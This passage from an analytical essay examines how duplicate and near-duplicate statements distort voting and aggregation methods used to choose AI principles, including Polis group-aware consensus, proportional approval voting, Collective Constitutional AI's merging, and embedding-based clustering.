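Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, criticise the use of the Schulze rule for this purpose. They call clone-proofness "a brittle axiom" because it applies only to exact clones, and they doubt that it is desirable even then. Suppose a model drafts 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 neutral statements as one, so the insulting statement wins.

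Chooi and colleagues would instead give each group of participants a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 49 per cent could block a statement only if all its members preferred the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives made up more than 51 per cent of the list. The 49 per cent could block the insult, because they prefer 99 of the 100 drafts to it. But if someone first removed 98 of the neutral drafts as duplicates, they would prefer only one of the two remaining drafts, or 50 per cent, and the veto would fail.

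Copies therefore matter under this rule by design. This design is easier to defend when one model writes all the drafts than when anyone can submit a statement. In an open process, supporters of the insult could submit enough copies to take away the minority's veto. Chooi and colleagues recognise that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

### How often near-clones change real results

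Delemazure analysed 2,581 votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five participants ranking four statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 per cent of these votes, compared with 17.3 per cent of random rankings of the same size.

Similar wording explains only some of the clones. If all five participants give the same ranking, every neighbouring pair in it is a pair of clones, whatever their wording. Many votes in the data are unanimous in this way or nearly so. Of the 15,486 pairs of statements, 1,240 (about 8 per cent) were exact clones, and another 1,220 were never ranked next to each other by any participant. With random rankings, each kind would make up about 3 per cent of pairs. Both kinds are more common when participants agree on the order.

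Delemazure also analysed 1,070 local elections in Scotland, with three to 14 candidates each, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate. None of these elections had exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. Across the elections, the closest pair had an average α of 0.24 and an average β of 0.44. Of the pairs with an α of 0.2 or less, 99.4 per cent were from the same party. Party instructions may have encouraged voters to rank these candidates together, whereas people voting on a list of principles get no such instructions about paraphrases.

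For both datasets, Delemazure tested how often deleting either member of a pair left the result unchanged, in the sense of Tideman's criterion.

| Share of pairs that passed | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, exact clones | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Habermas Machine, near-clones with α up to 0.2 | 85% | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Habermas Machine, all pairs | 62% | 62% | 48% | 54% |
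| Scotland, near-clones with α up to 0.2 | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Scotland, all pairs | 76% | 78% | 66% | 72% |

These figures must be the shares that satisfy the requirement, because instant runoff and ranked pairs score 100 per cent on exact clones. In the caption of his table, Delemazure describes them as the shares that "break" it. He left out the Schulze rule but expects it to behave much like ranked pairs.

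In the Habermas Machine votes, clone-proof rules keep their advantage over plurality and Borda even when some participants separate the pair and the theorem no longer applies. They are 9 percentage points ahead on exact clones and 10 to 14 points ahead on near-clones, but they still fail for about one near-clone pair in six.

Replacing plurality or Borda with another points system would not solve the problem. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* considers exact clones where a fixed share of participants, more than none but less than all, prefers the original to the copy. With four or more statements, the only points system that guarantees such a copy never changes which of the existing statements win is one that gives every position the same number of points, so all statements always tie.

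The weaker requirement was a poor test in practice. Every rule met it for at least 90 per cent of pairs in both datasets. In the Habermas Machine votes, instant runoff met it slightly more often for pairs that nobody ranked together (97 per cent) than for pairs with an α of 0.4 (95 per cent). Delemazure explains that when two statements are far apart, one is often a clear loser that is safe to delete.

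Of 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges, 22 had exact clones, and all four rules passed the full test for every near-clone pair with an α of 0.2 or less. These competitions usually had a clear winner, so the judges who separated a pair rarely decided the result.

### From five people to a thousand

With five participants, an α of 0.2 means one dissenter, so the Habermas Machine votes are limited evidence about a process with a thousand participants.

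They are a poor guide to how often exact clones occur. Even if each participant had a 99 per cent chance of ranking two paraphrases together, all 1,000 participants would do so in only about one vote in 23,000. The Scottish elections had up to 2,905 full rankings each and no exact clones, which is closer to what organisers should expect.

The failure rates for near-clones are harder to transfer to a large group, where the same α can have very different effects. In a group of five, a dissenter who ranks *z* between two near-clones makes their margins against *z* differ by 2, or 40 per cent of the group. Among 1,000 participants, an α of 0.2 means 200 dissenters. If they all rank *z* between the near-clones in the same order, the margins differ by 400, again 40 per cent. But if each dissenter is equally likely to put either near-clone on top, most of the effect cancels out, and the margins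 typically differ by about 28, or 3 per cent.

Participants who rank two paraphrases apart through inattention would probably be close to the second case. Those who object to "must" or "impartial" would be closer to the first, since they would tend to rank the same wording lower. In a large vote, a small difference in meaning is therefore a greater risk than careless ranking.

Small groups also produce more ties. Five first-place votes can easily split 2–2–1, and Delemazure counts a change in the set of tied winners as a failure. This probably makes plurality and instant runoff look worse than they would in a large vote. A longer list of statements has the opposite effect to a larger vote, because participants can rank more statements between two near-clones.

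The advantage of clone-proof rules is more likely to carry over than the exact percentages, since it also appears in the much larger Scottish elections. The five-person results would apply more directly to a design that Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest for large groups. The design would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, use the Habermas Machine to find a common statement at each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. If residents voted only at their own tables, one dissenter would make up a tenth of the voters at a table.

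## How agree/disagree scoring and a fixed-length list treat duplicates

To choose a list of principles rather than a single winner, the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI scored each statement by how widely participants agreed with it, then took statements from the top of the ranking until they had enough. Duplicates don't split votes under this method, because a participant can agree with every version of an idea. But duplicates can still change the scores indirectly and take up places on a fixed-length list.

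### Group-aware consensus

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, then multiplies these probabilities together. The result is the statement's group-aware consensus. With two groups, A and B, the score of statement *s* is:

*GAC*(*s*) = *P*(agree | A, *s*) × *P*(agree | B, *s*)

The score runs from 0 to 1. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. If everyone in one group agrees and nobody in the other does, it scores 0, however large the first group is. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) classes Polis's approach with "bridging-based ranking", which favours posts that people in different groups approve of.

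According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the platform estimates each probability as the group's "Agree" votes on the statement plus one, divided by all the group's votes on it plus two. A "Pass / Unsure" vote therefore lowers the score as much as a "Disagree" vote. With no votes, the estimate is one half.

In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues report scores from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The statements they selected scored at least 0.723. With two groups, a statement can reach that score only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group agrees with it. A bare majority of participants would therefore not have been enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority.

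The score protects a minority only if Polis classifies it as a group. If 10 per cent of each group rejects a statement, the statement scores 0.81 and passes. If those same people instead made up most of one group, it would fail.

Votes on one statement don't enter the formula for any other statement's score. If someone adds a copy of "The AI should be fair", and the groups and existing votes stay the same, the copy gets its own score and every other statement keeps its score. This is an advantage over plurality and Borda, under which a copy can change the winner.

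In practice, duplicates take up votes that other statements could have received, so the existing votes would not all stay the same. Polis's estimate gives a popular statement a lower score when it has fewer votes. Suppose 86 per cent of each group would agree with a statement. With unlimited votes it would score 0.74. With 139 votes, divided between the groups in proportion to their size, its expected score is 0.72, and with 34 votes it is 0.67. An idea whose votes are spread over many wordings can therefore score lower than an equally popular idea with one wording that many people saw.

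### How Polis forms opinion groups

Small and colleagues describe the grouping in four steps:

1. Polis records each "Agree" as 1, each "Disagree" as −1 and each pass as 0. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes and fills in every missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants' votes vary most and uses them to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. Because the filled-in averages put people with few votes near the centre, Polis then moves those people outwards.
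3. An algorithm called k-means divides the participants on the map into a given number of groups. It tries to make the squared distances between participants and the centre of their group add up to as little as possible.
4. Polis tries between two and five groups and chooses the number that best separates them. Its measure is the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close participants are to their own group and to the others.

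None of these steps uses the text of the statements. Ten wordings of one idea are ten separate columns of votes.

Other methods would produce different groups. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, accepts in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to find them, and defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret. Grossi objects that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views, and that principal component analysis was not designed for votes of this kind. He also thinks filling in missing votes is hard to justify democratically, because it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

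### How duplicates can redraw the groups

Before Polis reduces the votes to a map, the squared distance between two participants is the sum of their squared differences on every statement. If one agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, their votes differ by 2, which adds 4 to the sum. If the list has *k* copies of that statement and each participant votes the same way on all of them, the copies add 4*k*. Opposite votes on ten copies of one statement therefore add more to the squared distance (40) than opposite votes on nine unrelated statements (36).

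Copies have a similar effect on the map. If each person votes the same way on all ten copies of a statement, the votes have ten times as much variance in the direction of that statement as they would with one copy. Principal component analysis is then more likely to make disagreement over that statement one of the map's two axes.

This could decide whether a third statement makes the list. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 participants vote on every statement. Half agree and half disagree with L, "The AI should put individual liberty first", and the same is true of P, "The AI should avoid talking about politics". Opinions on L and P are unrelated, so 250 people hold each of the four combinations of views.

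A third statement, S, has 860 "Agree" votes. The 140 people who don't agree with S all disagree with P, but they divide evenly over L. If the list contains two wordings of L and one of P, and Polis forms two groups, the groups will divide over L. If someone then submits two more wordings of P, the groups will divide over P when Polis recalculates them.

| Invented numbers | Groups divide over L | Groups divide over P |
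|---|---|---|
| Agreement with S in one group | 86% | 100% |
| Agreement with S in the other group | 86% | 72% |
| Score of S | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The two scores fall on opposite sides of the 0.723 cut-off, although nobody has changed their vote on S. This result is derived from the formulas, not measured, and it assumes that Polis keeps two groups. With votes this tidy, Polis would probably find four.

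The example also works only if S is close to the cut-off. With two equal groups, regrouping can move a statement across 0.723 only if its overall agreement is between about 85.0 and 86.2 per cent. Unequal groups make this range much wider. Collective Constitutional AI had groups of 708 and 386 people. If a tenth of all participants rejected a statement and were all in the smaller group, they would make up about 28 per cent of it, bringing the score close to the cut-off. Any statement with between 82 and 90 per cent overall agreement could therefore pass or fail depending on which group its opponents were in.

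A change in the number of groups would affect the scores more. If 86 per cent of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 with two groups, 0.64 with three and 0.47 with five. But the organisers arrived at the cut-off of 0.723 by finding the score at which their list was long enough, so if all the scores had fallen, the cut-off would have fallen too. S would have lost its place through regrouping only if enough other statements had overtaken it.

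Copies of divisive statements have far more influence on the groups than copies of popular ones. On Polis's scale, votes on an evenly divided statement have a variance of 1, while votes on a statement with 95 per cent agreement and no passes have a variance of 0.19. Ten copies of the popular statement therefore count for about as much as two of the divisive one. The duplicates that Huang and colleagues list are mostly popular statements, because the organisers selected statements with high scores before merging them. Duplicates among the rejected divisive statements could have had more effect on the groups, but the organisers had no reason to merge them.

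A Polis conversation about Uber in Taiwan, which had 98 statements after moderation, gives some idea of how many copies of a statement it might take to change the main axes of the map. Small and colleagues report that the first axis, which separated supporters of Uber from opponents, accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in votes, and the second for 6.2 per cent. The first axis therefore carried as much variation as about 22 average statements, and the second as much as about six. If an average statement were unrelated to the rest, roughly 22 copies of it would replace the division over Uber as the first axis, but only about seven would be needed to replace the second.

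These numbers are rough. A more divisive statement would need fewer copies, and any statement would need more if participants saw only some of the copies. Accidental duplicates probably wouldn't change a strong division like the one over Uber. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI agreed on most statements, so the main division between them may have been easier to change.

Anyone could test this on the project's own data by combining the votes on known duplicates, recalculating the groups and comparing the scores. Huang and colleagues published the votes and the notebook they used for their calculations. Random variation in the algorithm should not obscure the result. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of Polis conversations, reran the grouping from six random starting points and got identical results in 97.8 per cent of cases.

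According to the same study, Polis starts each update of a live conversation from the previous axes and group centres, so it may keep an old division after new statements have shifted the balance. Moderators can limit the effect of a duplicate by removing it, because Polis then replaces all the votes on it with zeros.

However, removing many statements can leave people with few votes too close to the centre. The software is meant to move them outwards, but in 2021 Small and colleagues reported a bug in this step that counted rejected statements as if participants had voted on them. In Collective Constitutional AI, a participant with 38 votes on the 275 accepted statements should have moved to about 2.7 times their original distance from the centre. If the bug was still present, counting the 852 rejected statements as votes would have reduced this to 1.1 times. Small and colleagues planned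 to fix the bug, and it would not have affected the project if they had done so by July 2023.

### When the list has a fixed length

Even if duplicates leave every score unchanged, they can displace other ideas from a fixed-length list. Suppose 60 of 100 participants approve of three near-duplicate statements, H1, H2 and H3, and the other 40 approve only of F. If organisers take the three statements with the most approvals, the list will be H1, H2 and H3, with nothing that the other 40 participants approve of.

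Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, make the same criticism of Polis's list of most-supported comments. If 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of comments and 49 per cent with another, only the first set appears on the list.

Group-aware consensus would prevent a majority from filling the list with statements that the other group rejects, but duplicates of a statement that both groups like could still fill it. If 95 per cent of each group agrees with each of three wordings of a principle on honesty, each wording scores 0.90. A statement on accessibility with 90 per cent agreement in each group scores 0.81. A list of three would then contain the three honesty wordings and leave out accessibility.

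A clone-proof voting rule can still fill a fixed-length list with duplicates. Ranked pairs keeps clones next to each other in the ranking, which stops them from affecting the order of the other statements. But if one of ten clones comes first, the other nine take the next nine places, leaving no room in the top ten for any other statement.

### Proportional approval voting

One remedy is to give less weight to each additional statement that the same people approve of. Under proportional approval voting, each participant gives a list 1 point for the first statement on it that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins.

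| List | Points from the 60 participants | Points from the 40 participants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 110 | 0 | 110 |
| H1, H2, F | 60 × (1 + 1/2) = 90 | 40 | 130 |

A third H statement would add only 20 points, while F would add 40, so the rule selects two H statements and F. A hundred more wordings of H would not change this. A second wording of F would not give its supporters two of the three places either, because one H statement and two versions of F would have a lower score, 120.

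Organisers can use the same points to rank all the statements, adding the one that contributes most at each step. In this example the order would be H1, F, H2, H3. Grossi describes several such rankings, which are meant to stop the most popular ideas from taking all the top places.

Copies can still help a group that has fewer statements than its share of the list. *COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) allows for this in its version of independence of clones, which treats statements as clones if exactly the same people approve of them. Suppose the 60 participants had submitted only H1, and the 40 had submitted two different ideas, F and G. A list of three would contain all three statements. If someone then added H2, a copy of H1, the rule would choose H1, H2 and either F or G, so the copy would replace a distinct idea.

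*COWPEA* also requires that cloning one statement never cause one outsider to replace another. Proportional approval voting can fail this test. Suppose 19 participants choose three statements:

| Invented numbers | 9 participants | 2 participants | 3 participants | 3 participants | 2 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of | X | A | A and C | B and C | B |

The best list is X, A and B, with 19 points. If someone adds a copy of X that the same nine people approve of, the best list becomes X, its copy and C, with 19.5 points. This is a form of crowding, because adding the copy pushes both A and B off the list, though it makes some sense. A and B together represent all ten of the other participants, but when only one place is left for those ten, C represents the most of them.

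Copies can also affect weaker standards, such as Pareto optimality. A list is Pareto-optimal if no other list of the same length gives some participants more statements they approve of without giving anyone fewer. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) proves that a list can lose this property when copies make new combinations possible.

A proportional rule also doesn't guarantee variety when people who share a view approve of different statements. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) reproduces ballots on eight statements from a Polis conversation about Canadian electoral reform. The three statements that support proportional representation received 110, 90 and 88 approvals. The next most popular statement, which defends the existing system, received 40.

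The top three by approval are therefore all on the same side, and proportional approval voting would choose the same three. On the published ballots they score about 217 points, while the best list that includes the statement defending the existing system scores about 198. The three statements are related but not duplicates, and many participants approved of only one of them, so each adds supporters that the other two lack. The 40 people who approved of the fourth statement are about a fifth of the voters, too few to win one of the three places.

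The rule is least useful when nearly everyone agrees. If all participants approve of every statement, a list of ten wordings of the objectivity principle gets as many points as a list of ten different ideas. Collective Constitutional AI was closer to this situation than to the 60–40 example, because every statement it selected had wide support in both groups.

### Fair representation from incomplete votes

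Halpern and colleagues use two standards to judge whether a list represents its voters. Suppose *n* participants choose *k* statements. Justified representation requires that, in every group of at least *n*/*k* participants who all approve of the same statement, at least one member approves of something on the list. In the 60–40 example, *n*/*k* is 33⅓, so the 40 supporters of F qualify as such a group and a list of three H statements fails.

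Extended justified representation guarantees more to larger groups. If a group is *ℓ* times the size required for justified representation and its members agree on *ℓ* statements, at least one member must approve of at least *ℓ* statements on the list. H has 60 supporters and would need 67 for them to qualify for two statements. Proportional approval voting always meets both standards, and here it gives H's supporters more than the standards require.

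Neither standard would have done much about duplicates in Collective Constitutional AI. With 1,002 participants and 75 final principles, 14 people who agreed on a statement would have qualified for representation. But they would have gone unrepresented only if none of the 14 approved of any principle on the list, which is unlikely when every principle has wide support.

In a process with more disagreement, the harder problem is that most votes are missing. Participants in the Uber conversation voted on about 11 of the 197 submitted comments on average. Organisers can estimate each comment's approval from these votes, but they also need to know whether the same people approve of different comments.

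Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with three statements and a list that has room for two. Half the participants approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve only of statements 2 and 3. All three have 50 per cent approval, but a fair list must include statement 1, because 2 and 3 have the same supporters. Organisers can discover this overlap only if they ask some participants about at least two of the three statements each.

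Deciding in advance which statements to show each participant is therefore very inefficient. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some list lengths, the number of participants needed to guarantee justified representation grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of participants needed by 2,048.

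Their solution is to decide what to show new participants on the basis of earlier votes:

1. Start with any list of the required length.
2. Show each new participant the whole list, along with some other statements.
3. Use the votes to estimate how much each of the other statements would add to the list's score under proportional approval voting.
4. Add the best one, remove the statement whose loss costs least, and repeat until no addition would help enough.

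Having participants judge each new statement alongside the current list handles copies well. If a new statement duplicates one already listed, the votes will show that its supporters are already represented, so it will add little.

The method requires each participant to vote on more statements than the final list contains. For a list of 75 principles, each participant would have to cast at least 76 votes, twice the average in Collective Constitutional AI. The method also works best if all statements are submitted before voting starts. Halpern and colleagues warn that the guarantee would not cover late statements if too few people could vote on them, and suggest a deadline for submissions.

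They tested several versions on 13 Polis datasets, with lists of five, seven and ten statements and 20 votes from each participant. The version that reused earlier votes and showed promising statements more often reached a score sufficient for extended justified representation in 83 per cent of cases. Choosing the statements with the most approvals fell short of that score in 38 per cent of cases, even with every participant's vote on every statement. A list can miss the score and still meet the standard, so choosing by approvals failed the standard in at most 38 per cent of cases.

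In a separate test on votes from two politically opposed Reddit forums, about a quarter of participants approved of at most one of the ten most-approved comments. Proportional selection with access to all the votes reduced that share to less than a tenth.

For these results, Halpern and colleagues had to infer the missing Polis votes with software, and inferred votes may be more regular than real ones. They also removed comments with more than 60 per cent approval, because those would have made fair representation trivial. Every statement that Collective Constitutional AI selected had more agreement than that, so the experiment is most informative about the kind of statement the project left out.

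### Counting ideas instead of statements

Collective Constitutional AI avoided the fixed-length problem more simply, by limiting the number of distinct ideas. The organisers found 95 distinct ideas in the 58 principles of Anthropic's existing constitution for its models. Two people independently broke the public's statements down into ideas and settled their disagreements by discussion. The organisers then went down the ranking by group-aware consensus until they had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.

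Under this method, the organisers can include another wording of an idea already on the list without using up a place, then continue down the ranking. In the 60–40 example, if the three H statements were all wordings of one idea, a limit of two ideas would allow all three and then F.

Using a score cut-off rather than a fixed-length list probably made a substantial difference. Judging by the project's table of merged statements, roughly 110 statements passed the cut-off, and the organisers combined them into 75 principles. If they had stopped at 75 statements, they would have lost more than 30 of the lowest-scoring ones, along with any ideas found only in those statements. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative, which was to match the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution. If the organisers had done this before merging duplicates, the list would have ended after 58 statements.

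The researchers chose 95 ideas because they had not adapted their training method to the public's principles, and thought it was more likely to work if the new constitution resembled the old one in length and number of ideas. They did not choose the number to be fair to less common ideas, and the protection it gave against duplicates was a useful side effect.

The protection depends on people agreeing about what counts as one idea, and someone could treat "fair and impartial" as one idea or two. The more finely the organisers divide a popular theme, the more of the 95 places it takes up and the fewer remain for themes lower down. A voting rule applies the same calculation to everyone's statements, whereas here two people's judgement affected where the list ended.

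### Does a larger group deserve more principles?

Proportional approval voting was designed for committees, where a larger group naturally has more seats. Each extra seat in a parliament gives a party another vote and so more power. But a second statement that the AI should be honest adds no new instruction to a list of principles, though it may affect how much weight honesty gets in training.

A larger group may still deserve more ideas on the list. Sixty people can reasonably care about honesty, privacy and accessibility. If every group got one principle, five people would have as much influence as sixty. The proportional rule avoids this and still leaves room for a minority's ideas.

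Giving two places to H wastes one if H1, H2 and H3 are three wordings of honesty, but seems fair if they concern honesty, privacy and accessibility, because 60 per cent of participants support them. The votes can be identical in both cases, with the same 60 people approving of the same three statements, so organisers have to read the statements to know which case they are in.

Some researchers prefer a rule that counts only how many participants approve of at least one statement on the list. Grossi describes this as representing diversity instead of proportionality. Under this rule, a second H statement adds nothing, whether it is a duplicate or a new idea, so its place goes to any statement approved by someone not yet represented. This removes duplicates when the same participants support them, but it also leaves out a large group's other concerns.

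Representing minorities can also conflict with seeking agreement. Huang and colleagues left out the opposing seed statements on the common good and individual liberty because neither had support across the groups. A proportional rule could include both if each had enough supporters, which would give the model contradictory instructions. Bernreiter and colleagues found that real participants sometimes approve of conflicting statements, and propose selecting several viewpoints, each internally consistent. That could help a legislature understand a debate, but organisers who train one model still have to choose between them.

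The right method therefore depends on the list's purpose. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes the Recursive Public project, led by the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese participation group vTaiwan. The project team worried that too much emphasis on consensus would hide the range of opinion. They grouped statements by theme and displayed them all. The vTaiwan representatives said they use such statements to start negotiations in person. A proportional list suits that purpose, because people who disagree can then discuss it.

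The case for requiring support across groups and including each idea once is stronger when the principles will apply to everyone who uses a model. Greater support can then get an idea onto the list, but only once. If organisers also want to give larger groups more places on the list, they should merge the duplicates first. In the 60–40 example, the three wordings of honesty would then take one place and F another, leaving the third for a different idea.

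## How duplicates are found and merged

Organisers who want to count each idea once must first decide which statements express the same idea. They can judge the statements by reading them, use software to compare the wording, or look for statements that participants treated alike in the vote. Collective Constitutional AI relied on human judgement both before and after the vote.

### Rejecting duplicates before the vote

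When someone submits a statement to Polis, a moderator can compare it with those already on the list and accept or reject it. The Computational Democracy Project advises moderators to reject duplicates because this makes the best use of participants' time and votes. In its example, a moderator who has accepted "We need better traffic management" should reject "Traffic management has been really bad".

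Even these two statements differ slightly in meaning. A resident who thinks the city has managed traffic fairly well but could do better would agree with the first and disagree with the second.

Under the protocol in the University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation*, moderators reject a duplicate unless important nuances distinguish it from the existing comment. They have to decide which nuances are important, and two moderators could reasonably disagree about whether "impartial" adds enough to "fair".

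Both sets of advice favour whichever wording arrives first, even if a later one is clearer. Mistakes are also hard to detect, because nobody votes on a rejected statement and so there are no votes to show whether participants would have treated it differently from the one that stayed.

### Merging by hand after the vote

Moderators missed some duplicates in Collective Constitutional AI, so the organisers merged similar statements after selecting those with the highest scores. Three people did this independently and settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight in training just because several people had submitted it.

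The table of merged statements has 16 themes. Merging reduced about 70 statements to 34, and roughly 40 others reached the final constitution unmerged.

| Theme | Statements before merging | Statements after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity or lack of bias | 10 | 4 |
| Humans and AI | 9 | 5 |
| Avoiding harm | 6 | 3 |
| Benefiting humans | 6 | 2 |
| Racism and sexism | 3 | 1 |
| Fairness or impartiality | 2 | 1 |

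Statements were not merged just because they shared a theme. Of the nine statements on humans and AI, three against an AI controlling, ruling or leading people became one. Two on threatening or eradicating humanity became another, and two on helping people became a third. The remaining two, "The AI must respect human autonomy" and "AI should be clear in its intentions", stayed as they were.

The organisers sometimes had to split a statement before they could merge it. One participant asked for the AI to be objective and to encourage users to look at other sources. The organisers used that statement in two merged principles, one for each request.

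The published table lets readers check individual decisions, and some are questionable. The organisers combined "The ai should not hurt humans" with a statement about not encouraging users to harm themselves or others. The merged statement covers only what the AI encourages users to do. The original would have fitted better with "The AI should never be harmful to anyone", which went into a different principle. This mistake had little effect, because the final constitution still tells the AI not to cause harm. In another case, the organisers dropped a participant's request that the AI "show concern for all" when they merged the statement into one about preferring facts to opinion.

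The process also left some duplicates in place. The final constitution has separate principles for choosing the response that is as "reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible", the most truthful response, and the response most grounded in facts. In one case, merging added to the overlap, because the organisers turned three statements on kindness into "The AI should be kind, honest, objective and helpful" when other principles already covered honesty, objectivity and helpfulness.

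Huang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use discretion when they merge duplicates, set the cut-off for selection and reword statements for training, and that this could make the principles a less valid reflection of the public's views. To limit this, they had several people work independently and changed the original wording as little as possible. They don't report how often the three people who merged statements disagreed, which would help readers judge how much the result depended on who did the merging.

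Organisers could test whether the difference between two similar statements matters by rewording both for training before deciding whether to merge them. Most of the principles had to begin "Choose the response that", so "The AI must be fair and impartial" became an instruction to choose the response that is most fair and impartial. This rewording removed the difference between "must" and "should" but kept "impartial". If two statements become identical, keeping both gives the model no new information, although participants may still have cared about the difference.

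### Support for a merged sentence

Nobody voted on the merged sentences, and fewer people may agree with a whole merged sentence than with each original statement. Suppose 90 per cent of participants agree with each of three statements, and the organisers combine them into one. If the same 10 per cent reject all three, 90 per cent agree with the whole sentence. But if a different 10 per cent reject each statement, 30 per cent reject at least one part, and only 70 per cent agree with all of it.

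In general, let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₖ* be the shares of participants who agree with each part. The share who agree with all the parts is at least

1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) − … − (1 − *pₖ*)

or zero if this is negative, and at most the smallest of the individual shares.

The possible loss is larger for statements that only just passed the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI, such as one with just over 85 per cent agreement in each opinion group. The table shows what could happen if the organisers merged three such statements.

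| Who rejects the three parts | Agree with all parts, if each has 90% | Score of the merged sentence, if each part scores 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| The same people each time | 90% | 0.72 |
| Unrelated sets of people | 73% | 0.38 |
| Different people each time | 70% | 0.30 |

These calculations assume that people agree with a sentence only if they agree with every part. Some participants would probably accept a sentence if they liked its general meaning, and a merged version may be clearer than the originals. The results for true duplicates should also be near the top row, because someone who rejects one wording will usually reject the others.

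The risk is greatest when a merged principle combines different ideas. One such principle is that the AI should encourage the common good, inspire peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish together. A participant could easily want a chatbot to do the first without wanting it to do the other two.

The existing votes aren't enough to determine how many people would have agreed with such a combination. If Polis had distributed its statements evenly among the 1,002 participants, only two or three of them would have voted on all three parts.

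When organisers merge duplicates, keeping a statement that participants have already voted on is safer than writing a new one. Huang and colleagues merged "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial", which had passed the cut-off with its own votes, though some supporters of the shorter statement may not have wanted impartiality.

Organizers could also hold a second vote on the merged principles. Only about two dozen principles in the final constitution combined two or more statements in new wording, so a participant could have voted on all of them in fewer than the project's minimum of 30 votes.

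### Merging with embeddings and language models

As a process collects more statements, reading them all takes longer, and comparing every pair takes longer still. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents Grounded Constitutional AI, an automated method that turns large amounts of written input into a short list of principles.

Part of their input comes from PRISM, a dataset that includes people's written answers about the principles AI should follow. The method processes these answers in five steps:

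1. A language model divides each answer into separate principles. For example, it turns an answer about friendliness, unethical responses and remembering past conversations into one principle on each.
2. An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm groups principles whose embeddings are close together, while trying to keep different sets of values represented. Software then merges clusters that are extremely similar.
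4. A language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster as a single principle.
5. Software ranks the clusters by how close their members are to the centre, merges any that still express the same idea, and selects from the top.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which equals 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

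Bell and colleagues also extract principles from the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another. They group these principles with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each principle in its own cluster and keeps joining the closest clusters until none are close enough. They prefer this to k-means, the method Polis uses to group participants, because k-means needs the number of clusters in advance. If that number is too high, duplicates remain, and if it is too low, k-means puts unrelated principles in the same cluster.

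The final selection had ten principles, five from each source. Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare it with a constitution from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers principles from people's choices between responses without using their reasons. Forty-one preferred the new constitution for personal use, and ten preferred the old one.

This does not test the deduplication, because only the new constitution drew on the PRISM answers. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set. Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only candidate principles, because the people whose views went into it never saw the results. They recommend checking the final constitution with those people before using it.

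### How copies can affect the software

The number of copies can still affect the result after similar statements are grouped. In step 5, a tightly packed cluster ranks higher because Bell and colleagues treat closeness as a rough sign of consensus. Suppose a cluster's ten principles have an average squared distance of 0.2 from its centre. If someone submits ten paraphrases at the centre, the average falls to 0.1. The cluster then looks more like a consensus, although one person may have written half of it.

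Copies can also affect the summary. If a cluster contains 40 simple requests for fairness and ten adding that fairness may require helping people who have been badly treated, the five principles nearest the centre will probably all be simple requests. The addition would then be missing from the language model's input. Bell and colleagues tried summarising whole clusters, but for large ones this sometimes produced long principles that just listed the details.

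An organiser could reduce both problems by counting authors instead of texts, for example by letting each person contribute only one principle to a cluster, though this wouldn't stop someone with many accounts.

### Thresholds, chains and opposites

Bell and colleagues used a threshold of 0.42 for their main hierarchical clustering and 0.3 for the final merge. They call these similarity thresholds, but the values must be distances, because the lower one merges fewer principles. If distance has its usual definition of one minus cosine similarity, 0.42 corresponds to a similarity of 0.58 and 0.3 to 0.70.

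The only stated reason for the 0.42 threshold is that it was appropriate in the experiments. Organisers of another process would need to test thresholds on their own statements rather than copy that number, because a different embedding model can give the same two sentences a different similarity.

A threshold that seems accurate can still produce many false matches, because few pairs are true duplicates. The roughly 110 statements that passed the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI form about 6,000 pairs. The organisers put only about 50 of these pairs into the same merged statement. If software found all 50 but also wrongly matched 1 per cent of the other pairs, it would produce about 60 false matches, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. On the list of 275 statements, the same error rate would produce more than 370 false matches.

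Similarity can also form chains. Consider four statements:

- A: "The AI should be fair."
- B: "The AI should be fair and impartial."
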